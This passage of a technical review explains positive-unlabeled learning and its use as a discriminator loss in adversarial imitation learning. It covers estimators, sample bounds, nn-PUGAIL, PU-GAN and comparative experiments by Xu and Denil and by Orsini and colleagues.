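New methods still start from these formulas. For example, *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds a non-negative estimator for data in which one class is much rarer than the other. But it was hard to tell how much later methods had improved on the originals, because many papers tuned their methods on validation data with known negatives, which real PU problems lack.

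The benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares 17 algorithms on two image datasets and two tabular ones without relying on such labels. One of its selection criteria, *proxy accuracy*, applies the 2014 identity to validation data. For two-sample data, it is

$$2\eta \times (\text{share of positives accepted}) + (\text{share of unlabeled examples rejected}).$$

On average this equals the true accuracy plus $\eta$, so the classifier with the highest expected value is also the most accurate. In the example with 100 rollout states, it equals $0.72 + 0.54 = 1.26$, the accuracy of 0.86 plus 0.40. The other criterion, *proxy AUC*, is the probability that a random labeled positive scores higher than a random unlabeled example. On average, it ranks classifiers in the same order as AUC computed with real negatives, and it doesn't require $\eta$.

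Wang and colleagues used one-sample data for the main comparison. To correct the two-sample methods, they added the labeled positives back to the unlabeled set when computing $R_0(U)$. The table shows the test accuracy, in percent, of models chosen by proxy accuracy. A and B are two ways to divide a dataset's ten categories into a positive and a negative class.

| Method | CIFAR-10, A | CIFAR-10, B | ImageNette, A | ImageNette, B |
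|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 60.4 |
| Unbiased, corrected | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Non-negative | 82.0 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 69.8 |
| Non-negative, corrected | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| Best of all methods | 87.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 76.6 |

After correction, the non-negative estimator from 2017 trailed the best method by only 1.3 to 2.3 points. A different algorithm came first in each column, and the winner of the first column scored below both corrected estimators in the second column. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best in general and recommend choosing one case by case.

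The corrected unbiased estimator also did well, which seems to contradict Kiryo and colleagues. This is probably because the benchmark keeps the version of each network with the best validation score, so it can discard later, overfitted versions. A discriminator in an imitation loop has no such stopping point, because it trains for as long as the agent does. Without the correction, the non-negative estimator was up to 9 points better than the unbiased one. An overestimated $\eta$ makes the subtraction too large, and the limit at zero probably reduces the resulting error.

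The criterion used to select a model also affects its accuracy. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the uncorrected non-negative method had an accuracy of 82.0 percent with selection by proxy accuracy and 75.6 percent with selection by proxy AUC. AUC measures whether positives rank above negatives, but not whether the cutoff between them is in the right place.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets are fairly small. In *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that the methods still trail supervised learning on harder images, with a gap of 14.26 percent on CIFAR-100. They attribute the gap mainly to the networks' learned features, which overlap heavily between the two classes. Their method groups examples predicted to be of the same class and limits the influence of wrongly matched pairs. It needs neither negatives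 nor an estimate of $\eta$, and they report results comparable to supervised training.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*) trained a transformer with about 1.2 million parameters on artificial PU problems, so that it can classify a new dataset without further training. It takes the positives and the unlabeled examples as one input and returns a class probability for each unlabeled example. On 20 tabular tasks, it had higher average accuracy than four standard PU methods. An approach like this could suit data that change as quickly as an agent's rollouts, but tables with a few columns are much simpler than camera images.

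### How much data is enough

*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) bounds the number of examples any PU method needs in terms of the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. If $\eta$ is known, the numbers of positive and unlabeled examples needed to get an error rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best available classifier's each grow roughly as $d/\varepsilon^2$. Earlier work had shown that this many are enough, and Mansouri and Ben-David proved that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations, and extra rollouts cannot make up for having too few demonstrations.

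The problem is easier if some available classifier makes no errors. Then about $d/\varepsilon$ labeled positives and as many unlabeled examples are enough, and the learner does not need $\eta$. The learner considers only classifiers that accept every labeled positive and picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled examples.

When every available classifier makes some errors and $\eta$ is unknown, even unlimited data may not help. Mansouri and Ben-David prove this with a single situation $x$ that is positive either 90 percent of the time or 10 percent of the time. Both samples consist entirely of copies of $x$ in either case, so the learner can't tell which case holds. Whatever label it chooses, it is wrong 90 percent of the time in one of the two cases, where the other label would have been wrong only 10 percent of the time. In general, the learner cannot guarantee an error below

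$$\frac{\max(\eta, 1 - \eta)}{\min(\eta, 1 - \eta)}$$

times the best achievable one, here a factor of 9. An approximate value of $\eta$ improves the guarantee considerably. If the true value is 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.6, the factor is 1.4 with enough data. An estimate at or below half the true value is useless, as du Plessis and colleagues had already shown, because the formula then no longer penalizes the classifier for rejecting positives.

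For large neural networks, $d$ is so big that these bounds do not give realistic sample sizes. They are more useful for showing which kinds of data can substitute for each other.

### Adding a few known negatives

Sometimes a few negatives are available, such as rollouts that an operator has marked as failures. Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, combine the PN and PU risks with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

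$$R_{PNU} = \eta R_1(P) + (1 - w)(1 - \eta) R_0(N) + w\bigl[R_0(U) - \eta R_0(P)\bigr].$$

The last two terms are a weighted average of two estimates of the same quantity, one from the known negatives and one from the subtraction. Setting $w = 0$ gives PN learning, and setting $w = 1$ gives PU learning. Another version swaps the roles of the positives and negatives. Unlike most methods that learn from labeled and unlabeled data, this one does not assume that the classes form separate clusters.

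With unlimited unlabeled data and a symmetric loss, the variance of the combined estimate for a fixed classifier is

$$(1 + w)^2 \psi_P + (1 - w)^2 \psi_N,$$

where $\psi_P$ and $\psi_N$ are the variances that the positive and negative samples contribute to the PN estimate. For 50 positives and 20 negatives, with $\eta = 0.5$ and equally variable losses in the two classes, the best weight is about 0.43. The variance is then 18 percent lower than with PN learning and 29 percent lower than with PU learning. If there were 1,000 positives, the same 20 negatives would lower the variance of PU learning by only about 2 percent. Known failures are therefore most valuable when demonstrations are scarce.

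With a flexible network, the subtraction can still give a result below zero. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (2018) applies the non-negative limit to the whole weighted average. It also covers the case where the known negatives are unrepresentative, which is likely if operators record dramatic crashes but overlook slow or clumsy failures.

In *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026) examined whether weighting the same averages differently would lower the variance. For two classes and a symmetric loss, they proved that no other weighting has a lower variance than the better of the combination above and its mirror image. With asymmetric losses, such as cross-entropy, their more general combination can do better, and its advantage is largest when the labeled data are balanced between the classes.

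## Replacing the discriminator loss with a positive-unlabeled one

An imitation loop's demonstrations and replay buffer already provide the two samples that the non-negative estimator needs. Xu and Denil replaced GAIL's discriminator loss with this estimator and left the rest of the loop almost unchanged. They call the result nn-PUGAIL ("nn" for non-negative) and the version with the unbiased estimator PUGAIL.

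### From "expert or agent" to "success or failure"

GAIL trains its discriminator to predict whether the expert or the agent produced a state. In their 2019 preprint, Xu and Denil argue that the goal in most imitation problems is to complete the task, and that copying the expert is only a means to that goal. On this view, the discriminator should separate success from failure.

If someone labeled every rollout as a success or a failure, ordinary PN learning could do this. Early in training, the result would hardly differ from GAIL, because the demonstrations are successes and almost all rollouts are failures. Later, the agent's successful lifts would join the demonstrations as positive examples. Nobody has these labels, and a rollout without one isn't necessarily a failure, so Xu and Denil treat the rollouts as unlabeled.

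A high discriminator score now means that a state is typical of successful runs, not that the task is done. Xu and Denil's argument is about whole trajectories, but their discriminator scores single states. A demonstration of lifting begins with the banana on the tray, so those early frames count as positive examples too. The loss also assumes that every demonstration is a success. Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that the agent then imitates poor demonstrations as readily as good ones. Their method reverses the roles and treats the demonstrations as the unlabeled set.

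### The loss

With cross-entropy, the discriminator minimizes

$$L_{PU}(D) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[-\log D] + \max\Bigl(-\beta,\; \mathbb{E}_{p_A}[-\log(1 - D)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_E}[-\log(1 - D)]\Bigr).$$

GAIL's loss is the sum of the first two expectations, without $\eta$, the subtraction or the limit. Here $p_A$ is the distribution of states in the whole replay buffer. In principle, reusing old experience this way requires a statistical correction, but Xu and Denil left it out because they found it unnecessary.

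Implementers should start from the version in the 2020 proceedings of the Conference on Robot Learning. That version divides the formula above by $\eta$ and reverses its sign, because its discriminator maximizes the objective. Orsini and colleagues give the loss in the form shown above. The preprint's formula swaps the expert's and the agent's averages inside the maximum, so it subtracts $\eta$ times the agent's loss from the expert's.

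The agent's reward is also $-\log(1 - D)$, so the negative-class term, the second entry in the maximum, is the average reward of the states in the buffer minus $\eta$ times the average reward of the demonstration states. Xu and Denil set $\beta = 0$ in all their imitation experiments. With that setting, the limit takes effect whenever the agent's average reward falls below $\eta$ times that of the demonstrations.

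### One pass through the loop

1. Draw a batch of demonstration states and a batch of transitions from the replay buffer. A transition consists of a state, the action the agent took and the state that followed.
2. Compute the negative-class term from the two batches.
3. If the term is at least $-\beta$, take an ordinary gradient step to lower the whole loss. If it is below $-\beta$, take the reversed step, which raises the term.
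4. Give each sampled transition the reward $-\log(1 - D(s'))$, where $s'$ is the state that the action led to.
5. Update the policy on these transitions and rewards, then go back to step 1.

For step 5, Xu and Denil use D4PG, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy together with a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward. Meanwhile, many copies of the agent (128 in the robot arm tasks) add new experience to the buffer.

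To illustrate step 3 with invented numbers, let $\eta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, and let half of the buffer states be lifts and the other half failures. Suppose the discriminator gives 0.9 to the demonstrations and the agent's lifts, and 0.1 to the failures. The average reward is 2.30 for the demonstrations and 1.20 for the buffer, so the negative-class term is $1.20 - 0.5 \times 2.30 = 0.05$, and the discriminator takes an ordinary step. After some memorization, the agent's lifts score only 0.6, while the demonstrations still score 0.9. The buffer's average reward is now 0.51 and the term is $-0.64$, so the next step is reversed.

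Xu and Denil omit the discount on the reversed step. This probably matters little, because they train with Adam, an adaptive optimizer, and Kiryo and colleagues report that the discount hardly affects results with such optimizers. Step 4 recomputes the rewards, so a transition from early in training gets a new reward each time the loop draws it.

Xu and Denil tuned $\eta$ for each task (0.25 for a walking task, 0.5 for lifting, 0.7 for stacking) and kept it fixed throughout training instead of estimating it, although the true share of good behavior should rise.

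The unlabeled data does not have to come from the agent. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) applies the non-negative estimator to a fixed collection of recordings, so it does not treat any expert behavior in the collection as negative. *Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) uses PU learning to combine scarce expert data with general demonstrations that are easier to collect.

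### The ideal PU discriminator

The ideal discriminator follows from the loss by the same state-by-state derivation as for GAIL. Leave the limit at $-\beta$ aside for now. With unlimited data, a state $s$ contributes

$$-\eta\,p_E(s)\log D(s) - \bigl(p_A(s) - \eta\,p_E(s)\bigr)\log(1 - D(s)).$$

If $p_A(s)$ is greater than $\eta\,p_E(s)$, both weights are positive (or zero, if the expert never visits the state), and setting the derivative to zero gives $D(s) = \eta\,p_E(s)/p_A(s)$. If $p_A(s)$ is smaller than $\eta\,p_E(s)$, the second weight is negative, and the contribution falls without limit as $D(s)$ approaches 1. There is then no minimum, and the loss pushes the score toward 1 forever. The two cases combine into

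$$D^*(s) = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\eta\,p_E(s)}{p_A(s)}\right).$$

For example, suppose $p_E = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$ at some state. That state contributes $-0.69$ to the loss at $D = 0.99$ and $-1.38$ at $D = 0.9999$, and its contribution falls by another 0.69 each time $1 - D$ shrinks by a factor of 100.

With the correct prior, representative demonstrations and unlimited data, this cannot happen. The agent's behavior is a mixture, $p_A = \eta\,p_E + (1 - \eta)\,p_N$, so $p_A$ is never below $\eta\,p_E$. $D^*(s)$ is then the probability that a visit to $s$ is part of good behavior. A state that every run passes through equally often, such as the arm's starting position, gets the value $\eta$. Under these conditions, the negative-class term can't fall below zero for any discriminator, so the limit never takes effect and the unbiased and non-negative losses are the same.

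Real training sets do not meet these conditions. Two camera images are almost never identical, so nearly every demonstration frame is a state with $p_E > 0$ and $p_A = 0$ in the sample, which lets a flexible network lower the unbiased loss without bound. Assuming a prior above the true one has a similar effect, even with unlimited data. The non-negative loss stops the loss from falling indefinitely, but as Kiryo and colleagues note, its limit applies to an average and not to each example. Once the limit takes effect, $D^*$ no longer exactly describes the result of training.

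### Three kinds of state

Suppose every state is a grasp from above, a grasp from the side, or a miss. The expert uses the two grasps equally often and never misses. The agent also divides its successes equally between the grasps, and it misses less often as it learns. The table gives the correct prior and the ideal scores for either grasp.

| Stage | Agent: above / side / miss | Correct $\eta$ | GAIL score | GAIL reward | PU score |
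|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 1 |
| Later | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1 |
| End | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |

In the early stage, the PU score is $0.2 \times 0.5 / 0.1 = 1$. Later, the agent grasps four times as often, but $\eta$ is also four times as high, so the score is still 1. GAIL's formula has no $\eta$ to offset the agent's improvement, so its score falls. A replay buffer with equal amounts of data from the first two stages would contain the three states in the proportions 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The correct prior would be 0.5, and a grasp would again score 1.

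While the agent still misses, both methods give a miss a score and a reward of 0, so even the ideal GAIL discriminator scores a grasp higher than a miss. With the PU score, the reward also stays the same, which should make the critic easier to train because its old predictions don't go out of date.

That reward is unbounded, however, because $-\log(1 - D)$ grows without limit as $D$ approaches 1. In terms of the network's raw output $t$, the reward is $\log(1 + e^t)$, which is close to $t$ when $t$ is large. A score of 0.99 gives a reward of 4.6, and a score of 0.9999 gives 9.2. Two equally good grasps could get very different rewards only because the network is more confident about one of them. Clipping the reward at 5 would give all scores above about 0.993 the same reward.

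Orsini and colleagues tried limits from 0.5 to 50 on this reward, as well as no limit, and found that clipping helped slightly. Xu and Denil's pseudocode has no clipping, but their critic can only predict totals between 0 and 100. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 at each of an episode's 400 steps adds up to 98. A score of only 0.63 gives a reward of 1, so an agent that scores higher than this throughout an episode soon reaches the top of the critic's range.

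### Where an advantage can come from

Both ideal discriminators depend only on the ratio $\rho = p_E/p_A$. GAIL's is $\rho/(1 + \rho)$, and the PU version's is $\eta\rho$, capped at 1. The table compares them for $\eta = 0.5$.

| $\rho$ | GAIL score | GAIL reward | PU score | PU reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
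| 2 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1 | unlimited |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1 | unlimited |

Below the cap, both scores rise with $\rho$, so they rank states in the same order. The rewards are spaced differently, so a different policy can earn the highest total reward, but the PU loss adds no information about which states are good. Any substantial advantage must come from the cap or from how the loss behaves with limited data.

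Clipping the reward removes differences in reward between clearly good states. In the last two rows, GAIL gives a higher reward to the state that the agent visits less often relative to the expert, which encourages the agent to match the expert's frequencies. The PU discriminator gives both states the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one.

The cap does not stop the discriminator from using irrelevant features. An agent might lift exactly as the expert does, but with only half of its frames brightly lit, compared with 90 percent of the demonstration frames. All of its behavior is good, so $\eta = 1$. The ideal PU discriminator gives a lift a score of 1 in bright light and $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ in dim light. GAIL's scores are 0.64 and 0.17, so the PU loss widens the gap.

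With limited data, the two losses differ more. GAIL's loss is lowest when every demonstration frame scores 1 and every rollout frame scores 0, which a flexible network can achieve by memorizing the frames. Under the non-negative loss, these scores would put the agent's average reward far below $\eta$ times that of the demonstrations. The reversed steps would then raise the rollout scores again, so the discriminator cannot remain at perfect separation.

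This pressure roughly determines how much reward the rollouts receive on average, but not which rollout states receive it. Xu and Denil's preprint describes the loss as a regularizer that encourages the classifier to label some proportion of the unlabeled data as positive. Which examples it labels positive depends on the network's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to treat some inputs as alike. A network that treats a lifted banana in a rollout like one in a demonstration will reward the lift, but a network that responds more readily to lighting may reward the lighting instead. Xu and Denil leave open which architectures would favor the right examples.

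### The same argument for generated images

The preprint also raises the question of whether a PU discriminator would improve image generators, which Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the kind of model on which GAIL is based, trains a generator to produce images that a discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Standard training labels every generated image as fake, even when some look more realistic than some of the real images. Guo and colleagues instead treated the generated images as an unlabeled mixture of good and poor ones, and assumed that the good ones have the same distribution as real images. They expected the discriminator to concentrate on the poor images, so that the generator would improve those.

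With $p_{bad}$ for the distribution of the poor images and $\eta$ for the share of good ones, they derive the ideal discriminator

$$D^* = \frac{p_{real}}{p_{real} + \frac{1 - \eta}{\eta}\,p_{bad}} = \frac{\eta\,p_{real}}{p_{gen}}.$$

The second form follows from $p_{gen} = \eta\,p_{real} + (1 - \eta)\,p_{bad}$, and it matches the ideal PU discriminator for imitation below the cap. Guo and colleagues also prove that training reaches its optimum only when generated and real images have the same distribution, with $D = \eta$ for every image. This result is hard to reconcile with the distinction between good and poor images, because no generated image is then worse than the real ones, yet a prior of 0.7 still implies that 30 percent are poor.

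In most experiments, they raised $\eta$ smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7 during training. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. When they changed only the loss of a standard GAN, the FID fell from 43.39 to 31.02 on CIFAR-10 and from 46.13 to 16.90 on 64×64-pixel cat pictures. Across four types of GAN and five datasets, the PU loss improved 19 of 20 results, although all the runs used the same random seed.

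Much of the gain on the cat pictures came from steadier training. Across checkpoints taken every 10,000 iterations, the standard GAN's FID ranged from 19.32 to 95.31, while the PU version's stayed between 12.71 and 18.99. Their best checkpoints differed by less than 7 points, compared with 29 in the main results. With only 2,011 cat pictures at a higher resolution, the standard GAN failed to converge, but the PU version still trained. These results are consistent with the view that the PU loss helps mainly when data are limited and the discriminator overfits. They are only indirect evidence for imitation, because a generator receives gradients through the discriminator, whereas an agent learns from the reward alone.

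The PU loss did not always stabilize training best. When both methods used a least-squares loss, a relativistic GAN, which compares real and generated images with each other, had a lower average FID on the small cat pictures (19.85 against 21.28).

The implementation also differs from Xu and Denil's. Guo and colleagues' pseudocode follows the plain gradient of the clipped loss and has no reversed step. Their printed objective has a maximum where it should have a minimum, but the pseudocode is correct.

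Guo and colleagues compared four ways to set $\eta$ on the cat pictures. A constant 0.5 gave the worst images early on, probably because far fewer than half of the generated images were good then, but it gave the best images at the end. A constant 0.3 was more stable. A rapid rise from 0.3 to 0.7 gave the worst average results, even though $\eta$ was expected to rise.

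## What experiments with the positive-unlabeled discriminator found

Most of the evidence on PU discriminators in imitation learning comes from two studies. Xu and Denil tested nn-PUGAIL on three simulated tasks and found large gains on the two harder ones. Orsini and colleagues later tested the same loss in a much larger comparison, and other remedies usually did at least as well.

### Walking, lifting and stacking

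In Xu and Denil's easiest task, a two-legged walker had to move forward. In the other two, the robot arm had to lift the banana or stack a red block on a blue one, with the remaining objects in the tray as distractions. A policy trained on the true reward provided 50 demonstrations each for walking and lifting, and 200 for stacking. The discriminator received only camera images, which for the arm came from two cameras at 64×64 pixels. The policy received joint angles and other measurements directly and did not have to learn to interpret images, so differences in the results should come from the reward.

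The experiments compared four discriminators: GAIL on unaltered images, GAIL with augmentation, PUGAIL (the unbiased version) and nn-PUGAIL. Augmentation here also included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both PU versions also used augmentation, so augmented GAIL is the relevant baseline.

On the walker, all four methods came close to the expert. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the beginning and the policy could not learn. Augmented GAIL learned, but nn-PUGAIL learned much faster, reached a higher peak and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, the augmented GAIL discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million interaction steps. nn-PUGAIL's best performance on this task was far above GAIL's but still short of the expert's.

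The experiment is small, with five runs per curve and about 60 in total. Xu and Denil report the returns only as learning curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state exactly. They also tuned $\eta$ by a separate search for each task, a setting that GAIL doesn't have. They did not compare nn-PUGAIL with TRAIL's constraint on early frames. The results are good evidence that the PU loss helps beyond augmentation, but they don't show that it beats other remedies.

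The experiments also do not establish how much the non-negative limit contributed. Xu and Denil's preprint concludes that the choice of this PU algorithm is important, but its discussion of the arm tasks does not mention the unbiased version. On the walker, the unbiased version did as well as every other method.

### Blocks of a different shape

In another lifting test, Xu and Denil changed the distracting blocks. The demonstrations showed 5 cm cubes, while the agent practiced with blocks measuring 4 × 4 × 8 cm. A discriminator can separate the two sources perfectly using only the blocks, without using the banana. nn-PUGAIL still outperformed GAIL.

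This is surprising at first, because no rollout state occurs in the demonstrations, so the ideal discriminator would score every rollout state 0 under either loss. The limit in the non-negative loss probably made the difference. Its reversed steps keep the rollout scores from all staying near 0, and the unbiased loss has no such limit. Since every rollout contains the wrong blocks, their shape can't determine which rollout states get higher scores. The network must use another feature, and an obvious candidate is whether the banana is in the air.

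### Scores on held-out demonstrations

To see whether the discriminator was memorizing, Xu and Denil tracked how often it classified states as successes throughout training on the lifting task, with $\eta$ fixed at 0.5. They did this for four sets of data: the training demonstrations, held-out demonstrations, a fixed set of failures, and rollouts from the replay buffer.

GAIL's discriminator accepted the training demonstrations throughout but accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out ones as training went on. The nn-PUGAIL discriminator accepted 100 percent of both. Both discriminators rejected nearly all the failures, so nn-PUGAIL's high score did not come from accepting everything.

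This is the most direct evidence that the PU loss reduces memorization. It doesn't show that the discriminator recognizes the agent's own successes, because the held-out demonstrations came from the same expert as the training ones. Testing that would require labeled rollouts, and nobody had labeled them. nn-PUGAIL accepted more of the rollouts as the policy improved, and the share ended near 50 percent, which Xu and Denil describe as correctly approximating the class prior. But they had set the prior to 0.5 in the loss, which pushes the discriminator toward that value, and they did not measure how many of the rollout states were actually good.

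### From "largely eliminates" to an eventual decline

In their 2019 preprint, Xu and Denil wrote that treating rollouts as unlabeled "largely eliminates the overfitting problem in GAIL" and that nn-PUGAIL was better than GAIL on the lifting task "at convergence."

The 2020 conference version no longer includes either statement. In it, Xu and Denil compare the methods at their peak performance and add that nn-PUGAIL "does not entirely eliminate overfitting." On the arm tasks, its performance tends to level off and eventually decline. They suspect that the non-negative estimator's guarantees don't hold here, because they assume a fixed dataset and the correct prior, while the data change constantly during training and $\eta$ stays the same. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because if $\eta$ is still 0.5 when the agent fully matches the expert, the agent's ideal score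 is only 0.5, as in GAIL.

The decline matters in practice because someone has to decide when to stop training. In a simulator, they can use the true reward to see when the policy is at its best. People who learn a reward because they don't have the true one can't do this, and the held-out test may not help them either, since the lifting discriminator passed it throughout training.

### An independent test with seven regularizers

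Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which choices matter in adversarial imitation. Their ten tasks covered five simulated bodies that had to walk or run, and a five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained policy and one with demonstrations from a human operator. Each task had only 11 demonstrations, and the researchers kept only every 20th step. A hand episode lasts 200 steps, so 11 full-length demonstrations leave about 110 examples.

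They treated the PU loss as one of seven ways to regularize the discriminator. The others were:

- spectral normalization
- a gradient penalty, which pushes the steepness of the network's output toward a chosen value
- dropout
- weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small
- Mixup, which trains on blends of expert and agent data
- an entropy bonus, which discourages confident outputs

In the main experiment, they drew 25,334 random configurations for every task. Each used one of the seven regularizers or none, with equal probability, so roughly 3,200 configurations per task had the PU loss. An agent's score was its average true return over ten evaluations spread across training, so slow learning and a late decline both lowered it. For each regularizer, they compared the 95th percentile of the scores, which is about the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations.

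Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were only slightly behind, while the PU loss, the entropy bonus and no regularization did worse. Choosing the best settings for each regularizer did not change the order.

Part of the gap came from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. With the PU loss, the entropy bonus or no regularizer, the discriminator worked best at a rate of $10^{-6}$, between 100 and 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy. With the other regularizers, the learning rate mattered much less. Orsini and colleagues note that the PU loss and the entropy bonus change only the discriminator's objective, not the inside of the network, and suspect that very slow training then acts as a regularizer. If so, the PU loss did not provide enough regularization by itself. Xu and Denil also trained their discriminator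 slowly, at a tenth of the policy's rate, and used augmentation and dropout as well.

Random search can underrate a method that is sensitive to its settings, so Orsini and colleagues ran a second comparison. They fixed most settings at the values that had worked best, retuned the discriminator's learning rate and the scaling of its inputs for each regularizer and environment, and averaged over 30 random seeds. On the four easiest walking and running tasks, regularization made little or no difference, which agrees with Xu and Denil's tie on the walker. On the harder tasks, several regularizers did about equally well, and spectral normalization was among the best on all but the two tasks with human demonstrations, where the PU loss did better.

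### The bounded and unbounded versions

Kiryo and colleagues found that the non-negative estimator fixed the overfitting of the unbiased estimator on all four of their datasets, which makes it the natural default. The imitation results are less clear. Orsini and colleagues report that the "unbounded" PU loss did much better on the hand tasks, while the "bounded" one did better on walking and running.

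"Bounded" and "unbounded" refer to $\beta$, the slack in the limit on the negative-class term. Orsini and colleagues tried $\beta$ = 0, 0.7 and infinity. With infinite slack, the limit never applies, so the unbounded version must be the unbiased estimator. The finite values give the bounded versions, and $\beta = 0$ is the setting that Xu and Denil used for imitation. So on the hand tasks, the unbiased estimator did better than the bounded one, even though the bound is meant to stop the unbiased estimator from overfitting.

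However, the bounded loss was probably not the same algorithm as Xu and Denil's. Orsini and colleagues give only the formula with the maximum and do not mention a reversed step. If their code follows the formula literally, the discriminator learns only from the demonstrations whenever the term falls below $-\beta$. Take the memorizing discriminator from the lifting example, whose negative-class term was $-0.64$. Its next training step would depend on the version of the loss:

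| Version | Effect of the next training step |
|---|---|
| Plain maximum, $\beta = 0$ | Raises demonstration scores and ignores the rollouts |
| Plain maximum, $\beta = 0.7$ | Ordinary step, because $-0.64$ is within the slack |
| Unbounded | Ordinary step |
| Xu and Denil's reversed step, $\beta = 0$ | Lowers demonstration scores and raises rollout scores |

A discriminator that doesn't use the rollouts for long stretches can't adjust to the agent's new mistakes, which may be why the bounded version did poorly on the hand tasks. That doesn't explain its better results on walking and running, and Orsini and colleagues don't explain either result.

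The unbiased estimator may also have been safer here than in Kiryo and colleagues' image experiments. They had found that a linear model needed no correction. The best discriminators in the imitation study were small, with a single hidden layer, and worked with the PU loss only when they learned very slowly, so they were less likely to drive the loss far below zero. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the non-negative form is always better in imitation, or whether the reversed step would have done better on the hand tasks.

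### Human demonstrations

Human demonstrations give a discriminator more ways to tell them apart from the agent's episodes than a trained policy's demonstrations do. People pause to think, and in the door and hammer recordings they decided when the task was over, whereas the agent's episodes always ran for 200 steps. Orsini and colleagues note that an agent may be unable to match such data exactly. They also suspect that a few hammer demonstrations with low returns were failures.

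With human data, regularization helped more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates did better. The PU loss had its best result in the study on these two tasks, where it outperformed spectral normalization. The listed settings for that comparison are $\eta = 0.7$ and infinite $\beta$, so the version of the PU loss that won was the unbiased estimator.

One possible reason is the measure of success, which was the task's own reward, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the human demonstrations scored 1. The best agents in the main experiment finished at 3.73 on the door and 5.55 on the hammer, so agents could gain a lot by doing the task better than the operator. A discriminator that separates success from failure should suit that goal better than one that rewards close imitation. But nobody has tested this, and even an ideal PU discriminator would penalize the agent for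 differences in timing.

The comparison ran every regularizer with the reward $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which had worked best on average across the tasks. With human demonstrations, however, $-\log(1 - D)$ worked better, and so did a discriminator that saw states without actions. Xu and Denil used both. With these settings, the PU loss might have done even better, or spectral normalization might have matched it. Orsini and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions from only two environments with human data.

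### How the two studies fit together

The studies differ in so many respects that their results don't contradict each other.

| | Xu and Denil | Orsini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator's input | Camera images | Numerical measurements |
| Demonstrations per task | 50 or 200 | 11, thinned to every 20th step |
| Source of demonstrations | Trained policy | Trained policy or human |
| Used together with the PU loss | Augmentation and dropout | No other regularizer |
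| Main basis of comparison | Peak performance | Average over training |

Xu and Denil found that the PU loss improved a discriminator that already had other regularization on the arm tasks. Orsini and colleagues tested the loss as a replacement for other regularization and found it a poor substitute on most tasks. They never combined it with spectral normalization or dropout, so the most practical option, using the PU loss alongside one of these, remains untested on their tasks.

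The difference between synthetic and human demonstrations can't fully explain the results, because Xu and Denil's demonstrations were synthetic and the PU loss still helped. But their images gave the discriminator many irrelevant details to memorize, such as the layout of the objects. In numerical data, an operator's pauses and habits also give it irrelevant details to memorize. Both studies are consistent with the PU loss being most useful when the discriminator can easily tell the expert from the agent for reasons unrelated to the task. A standard discriminator already works on the easy walking tasks, so the PU loss has little to improve there.

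Neither study tested the combination most common on real robots, camera images with human demonstrations. Spectral normalization may compete less well with the PU loss there, since it failed in Żołna and colleagues' test with human demonstrations and two extra blocks in view. A direct comparison of the two on that task would be informative.

### Few tests since 2021

Researchers seem to have done little testing of PU discriminators in online imitation since then. Recent work on overfitting mostly keeps the negative label and changes something else. Zhang and colleagues, for example, rely on random variation in the rollouts and warn that too much variation makes the reward less informative.

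Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2025) argue in *Noise-Guided Transport* that an agent's behavior can serve as negative data because it is suboptimal for nearly all of training. They say that methods that learn from expert data alone, which they compare to PU learning, waste this information. Their method trains one network to reproduce the output of a second, frozen network with random weights. Training reduces the mismatch $h$ between the two outputs on expert data and increases it on agent data, and the reward is $e^{-h}$. The method worked on difficult control tasks, including a simulated humanoid, with as few as 20 expert transitions.

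That is a fair description of early training, but a PU discriminator does use the agent's data, and with a small $\eta$ it treats almost all of it as negative. The two views differ when the agent succeeds often, or when a mediocre rollout contains many good states, such as a sound grasp before the agent drops the banana. Blondé and colleagues obtained strong results without treating these states as unlabeled, which suggests that how the reward is learned can matter more than the labels when demonstrations are very scarce.

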